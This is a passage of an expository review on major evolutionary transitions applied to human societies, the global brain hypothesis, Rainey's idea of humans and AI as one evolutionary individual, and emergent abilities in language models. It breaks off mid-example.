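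But the exponents depend on where a city's boundary is drawn. A narrow boundary counts the wages paid in the centre but leaves out the suburbs where many of the workers live. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2015), Elsa Arcaute and colleagues drew thousands of alternative sets of boundaries for England and Wales. Most quantities rose in proportion to population whichever boundaries they used. Where they found a β other than 1, it varied considerably with the boundaries. This is a serious problem for the claim that the law is universal, although it does not show that American cities lack the effect.

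The formula also compares different cities at one moment, so it may not describe how a single city changes as it grows. Jules Depersin and Marc Barthelemy tracked traffic delays in 101 American cities over three decades and found that individual cities did not follow the curve suggested by comparing cities.

At least some of the advantage of big cities seems to come from what people learn there, not just from attracting more capable people. In *Learning by Working in Big Cities* (2017), Jorge De la Roca and Diego Puga followed Spanish workers from job to job. They found that workers in the biggest cities were not much more able to begin with. These workers earned more on arrival, their earnings then grew faster, and they kept much of that growth when they moved away.

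### When more contact helps and when it hurts

Joseph Henrich (2004) proposed a simple model of how the number of learners affects skill. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most do worse, but a few get lucky or have a good idea and do better. If a is the typical shortfall, s is the spread of results and N is the number of learners, average skill changes in each generation by

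−a + s × (0.577 + ln N)

A large population has more chances of producing an unusually good copy, so it can keep skills that a small one would lose. If a is five times s, skill improves with more than about 83 learners. If a is ten times s, it improves only with more than about 12,400. The gains taper off because they depend on the logarithm of the number of learners. Going from one million learners to two million helps no more than going from 100 to 200.

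Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost some of their tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia. Archaeologists still dispute both the Tasmanian case and the general link between population and technology in prehistory.

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of group size directly in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*. In a computer game, people in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 learned how to make an arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. Over repeated turns, they could then learn from other members' results. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned, improved on it more often and were more likely to keep both skills.

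The effect does not appear in every task. Nicolas Fay and colleagues (2019) had 543 people make paper planes. Those in the social-learning groups could study planes made by one, two or four people from the previous "generation". The planes flew further over time only when people studied one person's planes. The larger sets contained better planes, but people seem to have had trouble remembering so many and picking out the best.

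A group's size is also distinct from how connected its members are. In Henrich's model everyone can find and copy the best performer, so the group is in effect fully connected. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) varied the connections while holding group size constant. Participants combined ingredients to make remedies for a virus. Two separate routes led to better remedies, and the best remedies required products from both.

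In fully connected groups, people quickly copied whoever was ahead, so most of the group ended up on the same route. Partly connected groups kept more variety because people could see only some of the others' work at a time. When people on the two routes came into contact, they could combine the routes. Some partly connected groups found complex remedies that no fully connected group made.

This is direct evidence that more integration is not always better, but the result depends on the kind of problem. Derex and Boyd designed a game in which the approach that did best early on limited later progress, so variety helped. If there had been only one route, rapid copying would probably have worked best. In a later model, Derex, Charles Perreault and Boyd found that an intermediate amount of separation worked best, since groups with no contact cannot combine their discoveries. The digital programs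 of Cicala and colleagues also needed a little outside contact to solve hard problems.

Specialisation carries a related risk. Carmel and colleagues describe a model by Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza in which dividing a population into specialised guilds increases the number of skills it can hold, but makes it more likely to lose some when the population shrinks. For example, if only four people know how to make a lens, the skill can be lost if they all die in a bad winter.

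### Is a society an individual?

A society can have these advantages without being an individual. Arguments that it might be one usually begin with language, a new way to pass on information and the reason Szathmáry's list includes human societies. In the journal issue that Carmel and colleagues introduced, Daniel Dor argues that language lets people tell one another what to imagine, so a group can share in a single act of thinking. Institutions supply some of the control that kinship and policing provide elsewhere. Simon Powers, Carel van Schaik and Laurent Lehmann argued in 2016 that people can negotiate rules and pay others to enforce them, which makes cooperation worthwhile even among strangers.

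Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, tried to measure how far the process has gone. He took three criteria from earlier work on multicellular bodies and insect colonies: the number of members, their specialisation, and whether they can still survive and reproduce apart from the whole. He applied these criteria to the largest society known at each time.

| Period | Approximate population | Distinct occupations |
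|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherer tribes | Hundreds | 2 to 4 |
| Uruk, Mesopotamia, over 5,000 years ago | 90,000, with surroundings | More than 10 |
| Egypt, 4,500 to 3,900 years ago | 1.6 million | More than 60 |
| Roman Empire | Tens of millions | Several hundred |
| Today | Over a billion (China) | 5,412 (United States) |

Carmel thinks people became almost inseparable from their society when the first Mesopotamian cities arose, because small groups no longer had all the skills they needed. He hypothesises that human society is in the early stages of a transition in individuality, but says the idea needs a detailed theory and further testing.

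Like Chaisson's ranking by energy flow, the table lists only record holders and ignores declines, so its values would probably rise even without a general trend. Carmel also admits that there are no data on how often small groups broke away in the distant past, so the date for inseparability is an inference from the division of labour.

A bigger difficulty is that human societies specialise differently. In bodies and insect colonies, the first division of labour is between members that reproduce and members that don't, and it appears in groups of a few hundred. Human societies have thousands of occupations and billions of members, but no breeding caste. Carmel replies, following Eva Jablonka, that culture can change a society through its members' behaviour, so nobody has to give up having children. That may explain the difference, but it also removes one of the main reasons for calling the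 human case the same kind of transition.

Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, argues that the comparison fails at a more basic level because societies rarely reproduce. He builds on the second of McShea's four objections. According to McShea, one thing can outdo another under selection by leaving more offspring, growing larger or lasting longer. Only the first is good at building complex adaptations, because it produces many variants and tests them against one another. Societies sometimes found others, as Greek cities founded colonies, but they mostly succeed by growing and lasting.

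McShea also objects that people belong to overlapping families, firms, religions and nations, while a liver cell belongs to one liver and one body. People can change jobs, unlike a nerve cell, which cannot become a muscle cell. Cells in a body also tend to become simpler than their free-living relatives as the body takes over their functions, but there is little sign that people have lost parts in this way. He concedes that his judgements about how societies evolve are impressionistic, since nobody has measured how fast societies reproduce and grow.

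Some quantitative evidence supports cultural group selection, the idea that groups with better customs replace or absorb the rest. Price's equation shows that selection between groups requires the groups to differ. Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated in 2009 that differences between neighbouring countries account for about 8% of the variation in people's values and beliefs, but only about 0.5% of their genetic variation. Culture therefore gives selection between groups much more variation to act on than genes do.

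But the process is slow. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson examined records of warfare in New Guinea and found that 2% to 31% of local groups died out each generation. They calculated that a single useful custom would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Kim Sterelny, whose criticism Nejad Kourki also uses, thinks this kind of selection probably played only a minor role, since early human communities had few neighbours to compete with and people seem to have adapted faster than it allows. He adds that the competing groups are hard to identify, because camps constantly exchanged members and the larger groups that shared a language did not act as units.

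Dinah Davison and Richard Michod defend the idea by suggesting a different candidate. They think the new individual might be a bundle of traditions, such as the toolmaking, tracking and butchery that together make up big-game hunting. These traditions depend on one another, and people pass them on. Nejad Kourki objects that traditions are things people do, which makes them more like an animal's traits than an animal. He would still apply the broader idea of a major transition to human history, but drop the claim about new individuals.

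Nejad Kourki also worries that the comparison leads people to expect the wrong things. Carmel predicts that societies will control their members more as they become more complex, and proposes counting each year's new regulations as one test. Against this, Nejad Kourki cites the archaeologist David Wengrow and the anthropologist David Graeber, who argue that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, managed without much control from above. If they are right, a society can become large and interdependent without controlling its members as a body controls its cells.

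Nejad Kourki's view fits the evidence better. A city or state clearly has organisation that its members lack and can solve problems that they could not solve separately, but it does not meet the narrow definition of an individual. Closer connection would not necessarily change this. Carmel also considers whether the whole world now forms a single society. There would then be no selection between societies, unless this one founded others on other planets. The world society might still process information as one system, as supporters of the global brain hypothesis claim.

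## The global brain: humanity and its networks as one system

According to the global brain hypothesis, people and their communication networks are becoming one information-processing system. The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, one of its leading supporters, defines the global brain as the intelligence that emerges from all people and machines as they interact through the internet.

The idea of a global brain is older than the internet, and Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2011) traces its history. Herbert Spencer, who compared societies to living bodies in the nineteenth century, thought the comparison failed for the mind, because consciousness is concentrated in an animal's nervous system but present in every member of a society. The French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin went further, believing that evolution produces ever more complex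 things and that more complex things are more conscious. He expected the biosphere, the layer of life around the planet, to be followed by the noosphere, a worldwide layer of thought and communication that would form "a single thinking envelope" around the Earth. The Vatican suppressed his views, and his major works appeared only after his death in 1955.

Teilhard didn't explain how separate people would combine into one mind. In 1995, the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress suggested that a new level of organisation appears once a system has enough parts and they communicate fast enough. He said there would soon be about ten billion people, roughly the number of neurons in a brain. Heylighen calls this a coarse analogy and points out that the brain has closer to 100 billion neurons. Even an exact match would be weak evidence, since a liver also has billions of cells.

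The biologist Gregory Stock popularised a similar idea in *Metaman* (1993), which describes humanity and its technology as a superorganism, an organism whose parts are themselves organisms. He compared the growth of railways to that of arteries, and argued that famine and war persisted in regions such as Central Africa because Metaman's nerves and arteries had not yet properly reached them. A reviewer, Patric Hedlund, gave as a counterexample the wars in Yugoslavia, which had plenty of roads and telephones.

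### Metasystem transitions

Valentin Turchin, a Soviet dissident and the father of Peter Turchin, offered a more exact account of how new levels arise. In his theory, they come from control and not from numbers. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, which he wrote with Cliff Joslyn, gives the definition. Take any system S and make some number of copies of it, possibly with variations. Then unite them in a larger system S′, which also contains a mechanism that controls how the copies behave and how they are produced. S′ is a metasystem, and its creation is a metasystem transition. S is the scope of the transition and the number of united systems is its scale, which can be as low as one. If A is the highest activity before the transition and A′ is the new one, then

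control of A = A′

Valentin Turchin's *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977) applies this formula to the evolution of animals and people.

| What comes under control | New activity | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Movement | A cell can move, but without regard to its surroundings |
| Movement | Irritability, or simple reflex | A stimulus sets off the movement |
| Irritability | Complex reflex | A network of nerves combines stimuli with the animal's goals |
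| Reflex | Associating | The animal learns from experience, as a dog learns that a whistle means food |
| Associating | Thinking | A person can connect things never met together, and hammer in a nail with a bust of Napoleon |
| Thinking | Culture | Shared language and customs shape what people think |

In the chapter *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, Turchin adds that the controller begins to form while there are still few parts to control. The parts multiply afterwards, because the controller makes additional parts useful. If he is right, adding connections to a network without a controller is not enough to produce a new level.

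A metasystem transition is a much broader idea than a transition in individuality, because the new whole does not have to reproduce. Turchin's examples include an army formed from conscripts and a program that translates other programs into machine code. The joining of cells into bodies is a standard transition in individuality, but Turchin left it out of his sequence of activities because he thought it changed the structure of living things without adding a new kind of control.

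He did count human society as a metasystem, with culture as its means of control and science as its "super-brain". He also expected that people's nervous systems would one day exchange information directly, and thought they would probably merge into a single, potentially immortal consciousness. But he admitted that humans might prove unsuitable for further integration. He believed this was true of ants, because their brains have almost no information to exchange.

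### How the web was supposed to think

In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) described how the web could solve problems and how it could learn in roughly the way a brain does. When one neuron fires shortly after another, the connection between them tends to grow stronger. Similarly, if many people read page B soon after page A, the web would strengthen the link from A to B, or create one. Links that few people used would weaken and might disappear.

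The web could then use these links to answer questions by what psychologists call spreading activation. A program would activate the pages closest to the question, and each would pass activation to its neighbours in proportion to the strength of the links:

activation of page j = sum over all pages i of (activation of i × strength of the link from i to j)

Heylighen and Johan Bollen built a small prototype that returned "office" when they activated the concepts "building", "work" and "paper". To see how this works, suppose "building" has a link of strength 0.5 to "house" and 0.4 to "office", "work" has 0.5 to "job" and 0.4 to "office", and "paper" has 0.6 to "book" and 0.3 to "office". None of the three has "office" as its strongest link, but "office" receives 1.1 in total, while "book", the next highest, receives only 0.6.

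The web also needs a way to identify trustworthy answers. Google's PageRank algorithm treats a page as authoritative if other authoritative pages link to it. Each page's score therefore depends on the scores of other pages, so a computer can start with a rough score for every page and recalculate until the scores settle. Heylighen thought this would work even better if the links adapted to how people used them.

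Heylighen has studied how people tackle challenges and how networks coordinate their efforts. Someone who cannot solve a whole problem may solve part of it and pass on the rest. For example, one person reports that a program crashes, another finds the faulty line and a third repairs it. They need not speak to one another, because each leaves a trace of their work where the next person will find it. Biologists call this stigmergy, and ants do it with scent trails. On Wikipedia, an unfinished article prompts readers to add to it without an editor assigning the task.

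### What happened to the forecasts

Heylighen expected most of the developments he described to take place within 10 to 20 years, or by 2027 at the latest. He thought the superorganism itself would take about half a century to become recognisable to everybody.

| Forecast in 2007 | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The web learns new links from the way people use it | Search and recommendation systems learn from clicks, but authors still write most links on ordinary pages |
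| People get answers without knowing the right keywords | Language models and search engines do this routinely |
| Thinking "it's time to go home" is enough to summon and pay for a taxi | A phone app does it, while brain implants are still experimental |
| Computers have an immune system against attacks | Security software can detect unusual behaviour, but serious attacks are common |
| The distribution of goods is fully automatic | Robots work in many warehouses, but people still drive most deliveries |
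| The world agrees on values and standards | Technical standards are widely shared, but political values are not |

The technical forecasts were fairly accurate, but not for the reasons he gave. He thought the web could develop a high-level, creative intelligence without sophisticated AI programs if its streams of information could organise themselves. Instead, companies copied what people had written on the web and used it to train language models on their own computers. The models depend on the work of millions of people, but a few firms decide how to train them and what they may do.

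His political forecasts did much worse. He expected global institutions to become more important and governments, corporations and dictators to lose power over society. Instead, a handful of companies own the main search engines and social networks, and China filters its citizens' access to the rest of the internet. The World Trade Organization, one of the institutions he named, has not had a working appeals body since 2019. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, has reported that global freedom declined every year for nearly two decades, starting in 2006.

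### Are some groups more intelligent than others?

The hypothesis also assumes that connecting people makes them more intelligent together. Psychologists have tested a related idea in small groups. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single general factor usually accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation in their scores. Anita Woolley and colleagues asked in 2010 whether the same was true of groups. They had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and making moral judgements. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation between groups in their first study and 44% in the second. It also predicted how well the groups did at a further task, such as playing draughts against a computer.

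The factor correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with that of its most intelligent member (0.19). Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and shared the talking more evenly.

Other researchers had trouble confirming this. Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis did not find the factor in groups that worked together online, a worrying result for a theory about the internet. In 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people, in which individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and taking turns made no difference. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and concluded that the evidence for a general factor was weak.

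Christoph Riedl and colleagues responded in 2021 with a meta-analysis of 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skill did. The meta-analysis used much more data than the critics had, but Woolley and one of her 2010 co-authors also worked on it, so independent confirmation would be useful.

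Even if the factor is real, it only shows that some groups are consistently better than others. A group could score highly on it and still do worse than its best member would alone. Findings from groups of two to five people are also weak evidence about a network of billions.

### When a crowd stops being wise

Large crowds can be surprisingly accurate when people estimate a number independently and someone averages their answers, because many of the errors cancel out. An identity shows how much this helps:

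(crowd's error)² = average of (each person's error)² − variance of the estimates

Suppose the right answer is 100 and four people guess 60, 80, 120 and 180. Their average is 110, so the crowd's squared error is 100. The average squared error of the individuals is 2,200, and the difference of 2,100 is the variance of their guesses.

Now suppose they talk before answering. If everyone moves halfway towards the group's average, the guesses become 85, 95, 115 and 145. Each guess is more accurate, but the average is still 110, so the crowd's error has not changed. If the first three instead move halfway towards the confident person who said 180, the guesses become 120, 130, 150 and 180. The average is now 145, and the crowd's squared error has risen from 100 to 2,025.

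In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of Switzerland's border, and let some of them see other people's answers before answering again. Those students' estimates moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the crowd did not become reliably more accurate. In a larger experiment with 1,360 people, Joshua Becker and colleagues found that the effect depended on how people were connected. When everyone had the same number of connections, seeing others' answers made the crowd's average more accurate. When one person was connected to everyone else, the crowd moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not this brought it closer to the truth.

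Links that grow stronger with use could have a similar problem. In 2006, Matthew Salganik and colleagues let more than 14,000 people listen to and download songs by unknown bands. Some participants could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. In these groups, the hits were bigger but harder to predict, because different songs became popular in different groups. The best songs rarely did badly, but early luck mattered a great deal for the rest.

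Heylighen cited this kind of feedback as a reason to expect the world to converge on common standards. That is plausible for video formats, where using the same format matters more than which one it is. For questions of fact, however, convergence is useful only if people converge on the right answer.

### Does the global brain want anything?

A brain controls a body, but it's not clear what a global brain would control or what goals it would have. Heylighen answers that the market handles much of both the goal-setting and the control. The public's combined wants serve as the goal, and producers learn from prices what to make more of. The system doesn't need a central planner, just as a brain doesn't need a single neuron to run it.

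Prices coordinate people who have never met, but demand weights people's wishes by their money and need not add up to a consistent set of goals. In the 1970s, the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that even if every consumer is consistent, their total demand may not resemble that of any single consistent consumer. Heylighen also accepts that markets ignore costs such as pollution and that a government has to correct this from outside, but the world as a whole has no government.

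Humanity can sometimes act together. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible, and the ozone layer is now recovering. Measurements of climate change are just as public, but annual carbon dioxide emissions are much higher than when governments signed the first climate treaty in 1992. In both cases, the outcome depended on negotiations between governments as well as on better information.

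Supporters have acknowledged the gap. Heylighen and the psychologist Donald Campbell concluded in a 1995 paper, listed in Principia Cybernetica Web's *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*, that humanity could not yet be seen as a superorganism. *Information-energy metasystem model* argues that humanity is becoming one, but calls humanity's present control systems inadequate. By Turchin's definition, a metasystem must have a mechanism that controls its parts, so a worldwide metasystem is at best incomplete.

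Critics can also object that the hypothesis is hard to refute, since almost any new connection between people looks like progress towards a global brain. Heylighen replies that his model makes specific predictions. He says he would not abandon it over one failure, but that several would be reason enough to look for a better model. By that standard, the failed political forecasts should count heavily. His successful predictions count for less, because he concedes that a weaker theory of social development could probably have produced most of the general ones. He thinks the superorganism model adds detailed predictions, such as the computer immune system and fully automatic distribution, but those have only partly come true.

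### Freedom inside a superorganism

People in power have long compared society to a body to defend their position. According to a Roman story, the consul Menenius Agrippa calmed rebellious commoners by telling them that if the hands rebelled against the other organs, the whole body would die. Turchin warned that a crude version of his own theory could lead to a fascist kind of state. He thought such a state would eventually decay because it would destroy the individual creativity that further progress depends on.

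Heylighen makes a similar argument from cybernetics. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a controller needs at least as many possible responses as there are kinds of disturbance. No central authority can match the variety of a whole society, so an efficient superorganism should leave most decisions to its members and encourage them to differ. Soviet planners, for example, could not work out how many shoes people needed. Heylighen accepts that integration requires common rules but compares them to traffic laws, which take away the freedom to drive on either side of the road but make travel much easier.

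This is a good argument against central planning, but it doesn't guarantee freedom. A controller can also satisfy Ashby's law by reducing the variety of what it controls, and governments do this when they censor opinions or punish unusual behaviour. Computers also make it easier to watch people. Scientific American's *Dragging Humanity up the Shining Hills of a GIS Map* raises this concern about a smaller project, the biologist David Sloan Wilson's plan for a city "nervous system" that would combine data on health, schools and crime. Wilson relied on the rules for research on human subjects to protect privacy, which the reviewer thought put too much trust in experts. Another weakness of Heylighen's argument is that it rests on freedom's usefulness to the whole. If a society could solve its problems just as well with less free members, the argument would provide no reason to leave them alone.

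## Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

A global brain could exist without reproducing, so it would not have to be a new individual in the narrow sense. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey, one of the researchers behind the *Pseudomonas* experiment, suggests that people and AI systems could become a single unit that does reproduce and evolve by natural selection.

### Why an AI partner and not a human hive

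Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, first considers whether people could come to live like honeybees, with whole societies as the new individuals. He thinks this very unlikely, partly because human societies do not reproduce as beehives do. He compares one society expanding and replacing another to grey squirrels displacing red ones in Britain.

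A government could in principle force societies to reproduce. It could assign everyone to a group, forbid people to move or have children outside it, and split the groups that met some target to replace those that failed. But every group would be a genetic mixture, so its offspring might not resemble it, and members would gain by breaking any rule that put them at a disadvantage. The system would last only as long as somebody outside the groups enforced it. A breeding caste would remove this problem, but Rainey calls that possibility "infinitely remote" and its reality "truly horrific".

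A union of humans and AI would be an egalitarian transition, like the merger that produced complex cells, and nobody would have to give up having children. But it is hard to get two unlike partners to pass to the next generation together. Rainey proposes scaffolding, in which outside conditions keep the partners together from one generation to the next until they can do so themselves.

He illustrates the idea with two strains of bacteria that differ only in colour, one red and one green. His colleagues grew 60 mixed communities in separate wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to yellow, the colour of an equal mix, and started two new communities from each with samples of about 100 cells. After 35 rounds the communities were still mixed. When the researchers instead picked the 30 survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain took over every well.

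Selection between communities outweighed the green cells' advantage within them, even though the two strains did not need each other. Models suggest that if this selection continued, the strains would evolve interactions that kept the mix stable without outside help, but the experiment did not reach that stage.

### An AI passed from parent to child

In Rainey's thought experiment, the law requires everyone to have an AI device that learns from its owner. When a couple has a child, they copy the contents of a parent's device to a new one for the child. The copy keeps learning as the child grows up, and the child later passes the altered version to the next generation. The AI can therefore be inherited without entering human DNA. Rainey points out that parents already hand down phones with their apps and information still on them.

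Natural selection can act on these pairs if three conditions hold:

1. The pairs differ from one another.
2. Children inherit both partners together, so that a child's pair resembles the parent's.
3. Some pairs leave more offspring than others because of how the person and the AI work together.

A simple calculation shows why the second condition matters so much. Suppose there are two kinds of people and two kinds of AI, all equally common, and each kind of AI suits one kind of person. Half of all pairs are well matched at the start, and these leave 10% more children. Each child takes after one parent and receives a copy of that parent's AI. If m is the share of well-matched pairs, the share in the next generation is

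m′ = 1.1m / (1 + 0.1m)

The share of well-matched pairs rises from 50% to 52.4% in one generation and to 72% after ten. No kind of person or AI has become more common, so selection has favoured only the combination. If children instead receive an AI at random, the share returns to 50% every generation, however many children the well-matched pairs had. If half the children inherit an AI and half receive one at random, the share levels off at about 52%.

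Real inheritance would be more complicated because children mix the genes of two parents, which breaks up good matches. Rainey expects that copying the AI from a single parent would work best, as it does for mitochondria.

One objection is that this could apply to a hammer. Tools affect survival, people pass on their designs, and users come to depend on them. Rainey accepts the similarity but replies that a hammer hardly responds to its user, while an AI can learn from a person and immediately change what that person does. This is a good reason to expect dependence to grow faster, but it doesn't establish inheritance. Rainey gives a better answer in an earlier preprint of *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, arguing that people have to make tools anew in each generation, so a tool and its user form no line of descent. An AI that children receive with its learning intact could be different.

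### One shared system or many inherited ones

In 2025, Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg published an essay on the subject in the journal PNAS. In its opening, quoted by Bownds (2025) in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, they ask the reader to imagine a worldwide AI system that learns from humanity and shapes it in turn, but does not replicate.

*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) reports that the essay's early signs of such a union include AI's influence on people's choice of partner, careers and access to education. People also train AI systems that then change how people behave, and may find it harder to manage without these systems. Eventually, humans might supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the centre for information.

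A single system that leaves no copies cannot serve as the inherited AI in the thought experiment. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) addresses this by distinguishing three routes. "Autogenic" means that the new component comes from within a lineage, as AI comes from humans. The microbes that formed the first complex cell, by contrast, had evolved separately.

His clearest biological example of a lineage arising from within is transmissible cancer. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, tumour cells pass from one animal to another and have evolved over many generations as separate populations. They are only a partial precedent because they still harm their hosts. The rest of the precedent comes from experiments like the one in which *Pseudomonas* cheats became a mat's means of reproduction.

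| Route | How the AI continues | Could it produce a new individual? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | Developers retrain and update it, but it has no offspring | No, it only alters how selection acts on people |
| Reproducing AI | AI systems copy themselves and evolve as a separate lineage, which becomes tied to people | Yes, if the two lineages come to reproduce together |
| Inherited AI | Children receive AI systems that carry over what their parents' systems learned | Yes, and Rainey considers this the clearest candidate |

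Rainey puts today's language models in the first row. He allows for a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only when paired with a particular AI system. Selection might then begin to favour some combinations of people and AI, but only the people would reproduce. The worldwide system described in the 2025 essay could therefore guide human evolution for a very long time without becoming part of a new individual.

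### How today's AI systems measure up

Today's systems partly meet the condition that pairs differ. Companies train a model once and run it for millions of people, so most of what a user relies on is the same for everybody. The differences come from saved memories, personal instructions and past conversations. Rainey's idea could still hold with this limited variation. Humans share nearly all their DNA, and selection acts on the small part that varies, so it could in principle act on these personal differences too.

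Inheritance is much weaker. A child normally starts a new account with an empty history. Even if parents passed on everything their AI had stored about them, a different model would soon be using it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT about two years later. New models descend from old ones in that developers reuse code, data and methods, but developers choose what to keep based on tests, costs and sales, not on how many children their users have. The human and AI lineages therefore do not stay paired across generations, as in the calculation when children receive an AI at random.

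AI could plausibly affect how many children people have, since it influences whom they meet, how they look after their health and where they work. Rainey lists such influences but does not measure their effect. Finding that AI users have more or fewer children than other people would not be enough, because the difference would have to depend on which AI they had, and their children would have to inherit that AI.

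Selection on families is also slow. Ten human generations take 250 to 300 years, while developers replace their models every year or two, so deliberate redesign would almost certainly swamp the effect of selection over that period. Rainey expects the process to go faster because AI can learn, but learning would only make people dependent on AI sooner. Dependence does not make two things reproduce together, as people's existing dependence on the power grid shows.

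Rapid copying could even work against a union. A version of an AI that people find hard to stop using could spread even if its users have fewer children, much like a mitochondrion that multiplies at its cell's expense. Rainey accepts that independently evolving AI systems could come into conflict with people, and that keeping them aligned would take policing, sanctions or a choice of partners. If children could get their AI only from their parents, its spread would depend on how many children its users had, but people could no longer switch to a better one.

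Dependence is not enough to make a shared mind either. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) responds to the PNAS essay by asking what would make a person and an AI one cognitive individual. In his view, they would have to maintain memories of events together, use them in many kinds of task and revise them in light of the person's goals. One test is whether the AI's reminders measurably change what the person later recalls and the person's recollections change the AI's records. Shi ranks integration on five levels, from using a tool to sharing a mind, and considers the highest "not established". He offers this as an addition to Rainey and Hochberg's idea, not a refutation. By his criteria, a person and an AI might become one evolutionary individual without forming a new intelligence.

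### Businesses that copy themselves

Selection may be more likely to act on humans and AI together in businesses than in families. Businesses compete and vary, but they seldom produce offspring, partly because training people and rebuilding an organisation elsewhere is expensive. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* suggests that AI could change this. A company whose routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were all in its AI systems could copy them to a new site, hire people there and so produce a working descendant.

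Schönfeldt develops the same idea in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. He argues that advanced AI agents could give such businesses an advantage over those staffed only by people, and that competition would then favour the ones that copied themselves successfully. His results are preliminary and purely theoretical.

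This version deals with two of the objections, because a business could copy itself in months and pass its AI directly to the copy. But the copy would not inherit the staff. New employees would come from the general population, could leave for another company, and would have their children outside the business. The evolving unit would be an organisation that recruits people, and its effect on human heredity could be small. Rainey expects such businesses to select, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines. That could change working life a great deal without making employees part of a new individual the way mitochondria are part of a cell.

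### How seriously to take it, and what rules could change

Rainey has become more cautious about the thesis. In 2023 he called some transitions between humans and AI "imminently realizable". The 2025 essay describes its question as "more speculative" than current worries about AI safety, and the 2026 paper also calls its analysis of humans and AI speculative. The preprint describes the example of the inherited device as "naive", although Rainey still thinks it illustrates the principle. Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) states that the paper "does not predict that this will happen". The paper aims to set out how to recognise such a transition, which is more defensible given how far present AI systems are from meeting the conditions.

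A transition of this kind could harm people, which is a reason to think about it early. In every known case, the parts lost much of their independence. Rainey warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential to the whole but controlled by their partner, and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg says such a transition would not necessarily be threatening, because earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life.

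Both think the outcome depends more on institutions than on technology. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), they find it hard to predict whether a transition would be adaptive, and want people to steer it towards cooperation while keeping human agency. In 2023, Rainey particularly feared that a state or religious group would interfere with what parents passed on, and give children AI systems that bias their behaviour towards its goals.

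The thought experiment also suggests how a society could prevent such a transition. The thought experiment depends on a rule that makes parents copy their AI for their children, and no such rule exists. If every child had the right to start with a blank AI, or to choose one from any provider, the human-AI pairs would have little to inherit.

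## Language models: abilities that appear with scale

Rainey's idea concerns AI systems joined to people. Language models can be used to test a simpler idea, that a system can gain new abilities just by growing. A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts repeatedly to improve its predictions. The largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

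Language models did not form from independent units that joined together. Their parameters never worked alone, and they cannot compete with one another because a single procedure sets them all. The models don't reproduce either. The useful comparison is therefore between smaller and larger models of the same kind, and researchers dispute whether abilities appear gradually or abruptly as models grow.

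### The jumps of 2022

As developers add parameters, data and computing power, a model's average error in predicting text, called the loss, falls smoothly and predictably. Performance on particular tasks can appear to improve suddenly. In one set of results, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not predict it. They collected published results for several model families, including GPT-3 and four from Google and DeepMind. In many of the tests, the prompt included a few worked examples, but the model received no further training.

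| Task | Model family | Parameters when the ability appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering truthfully where people often hold false beliefs | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

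The last task shows that a failure can be misleading. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suspected the model's design was at fault. PaLM later succeeded with the same basic design and about three times as many parameters.

But size is not the only factor, and abilities can appear in smaller models than the table lists. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where models with 137 and 175 billion had not, possibly because it had better training data. Researchers first found that training a model to follow instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters or more, but later got similar behaviour from models with 11 billion and 1.3 billion.

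### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. If the errors are independent, then

score ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

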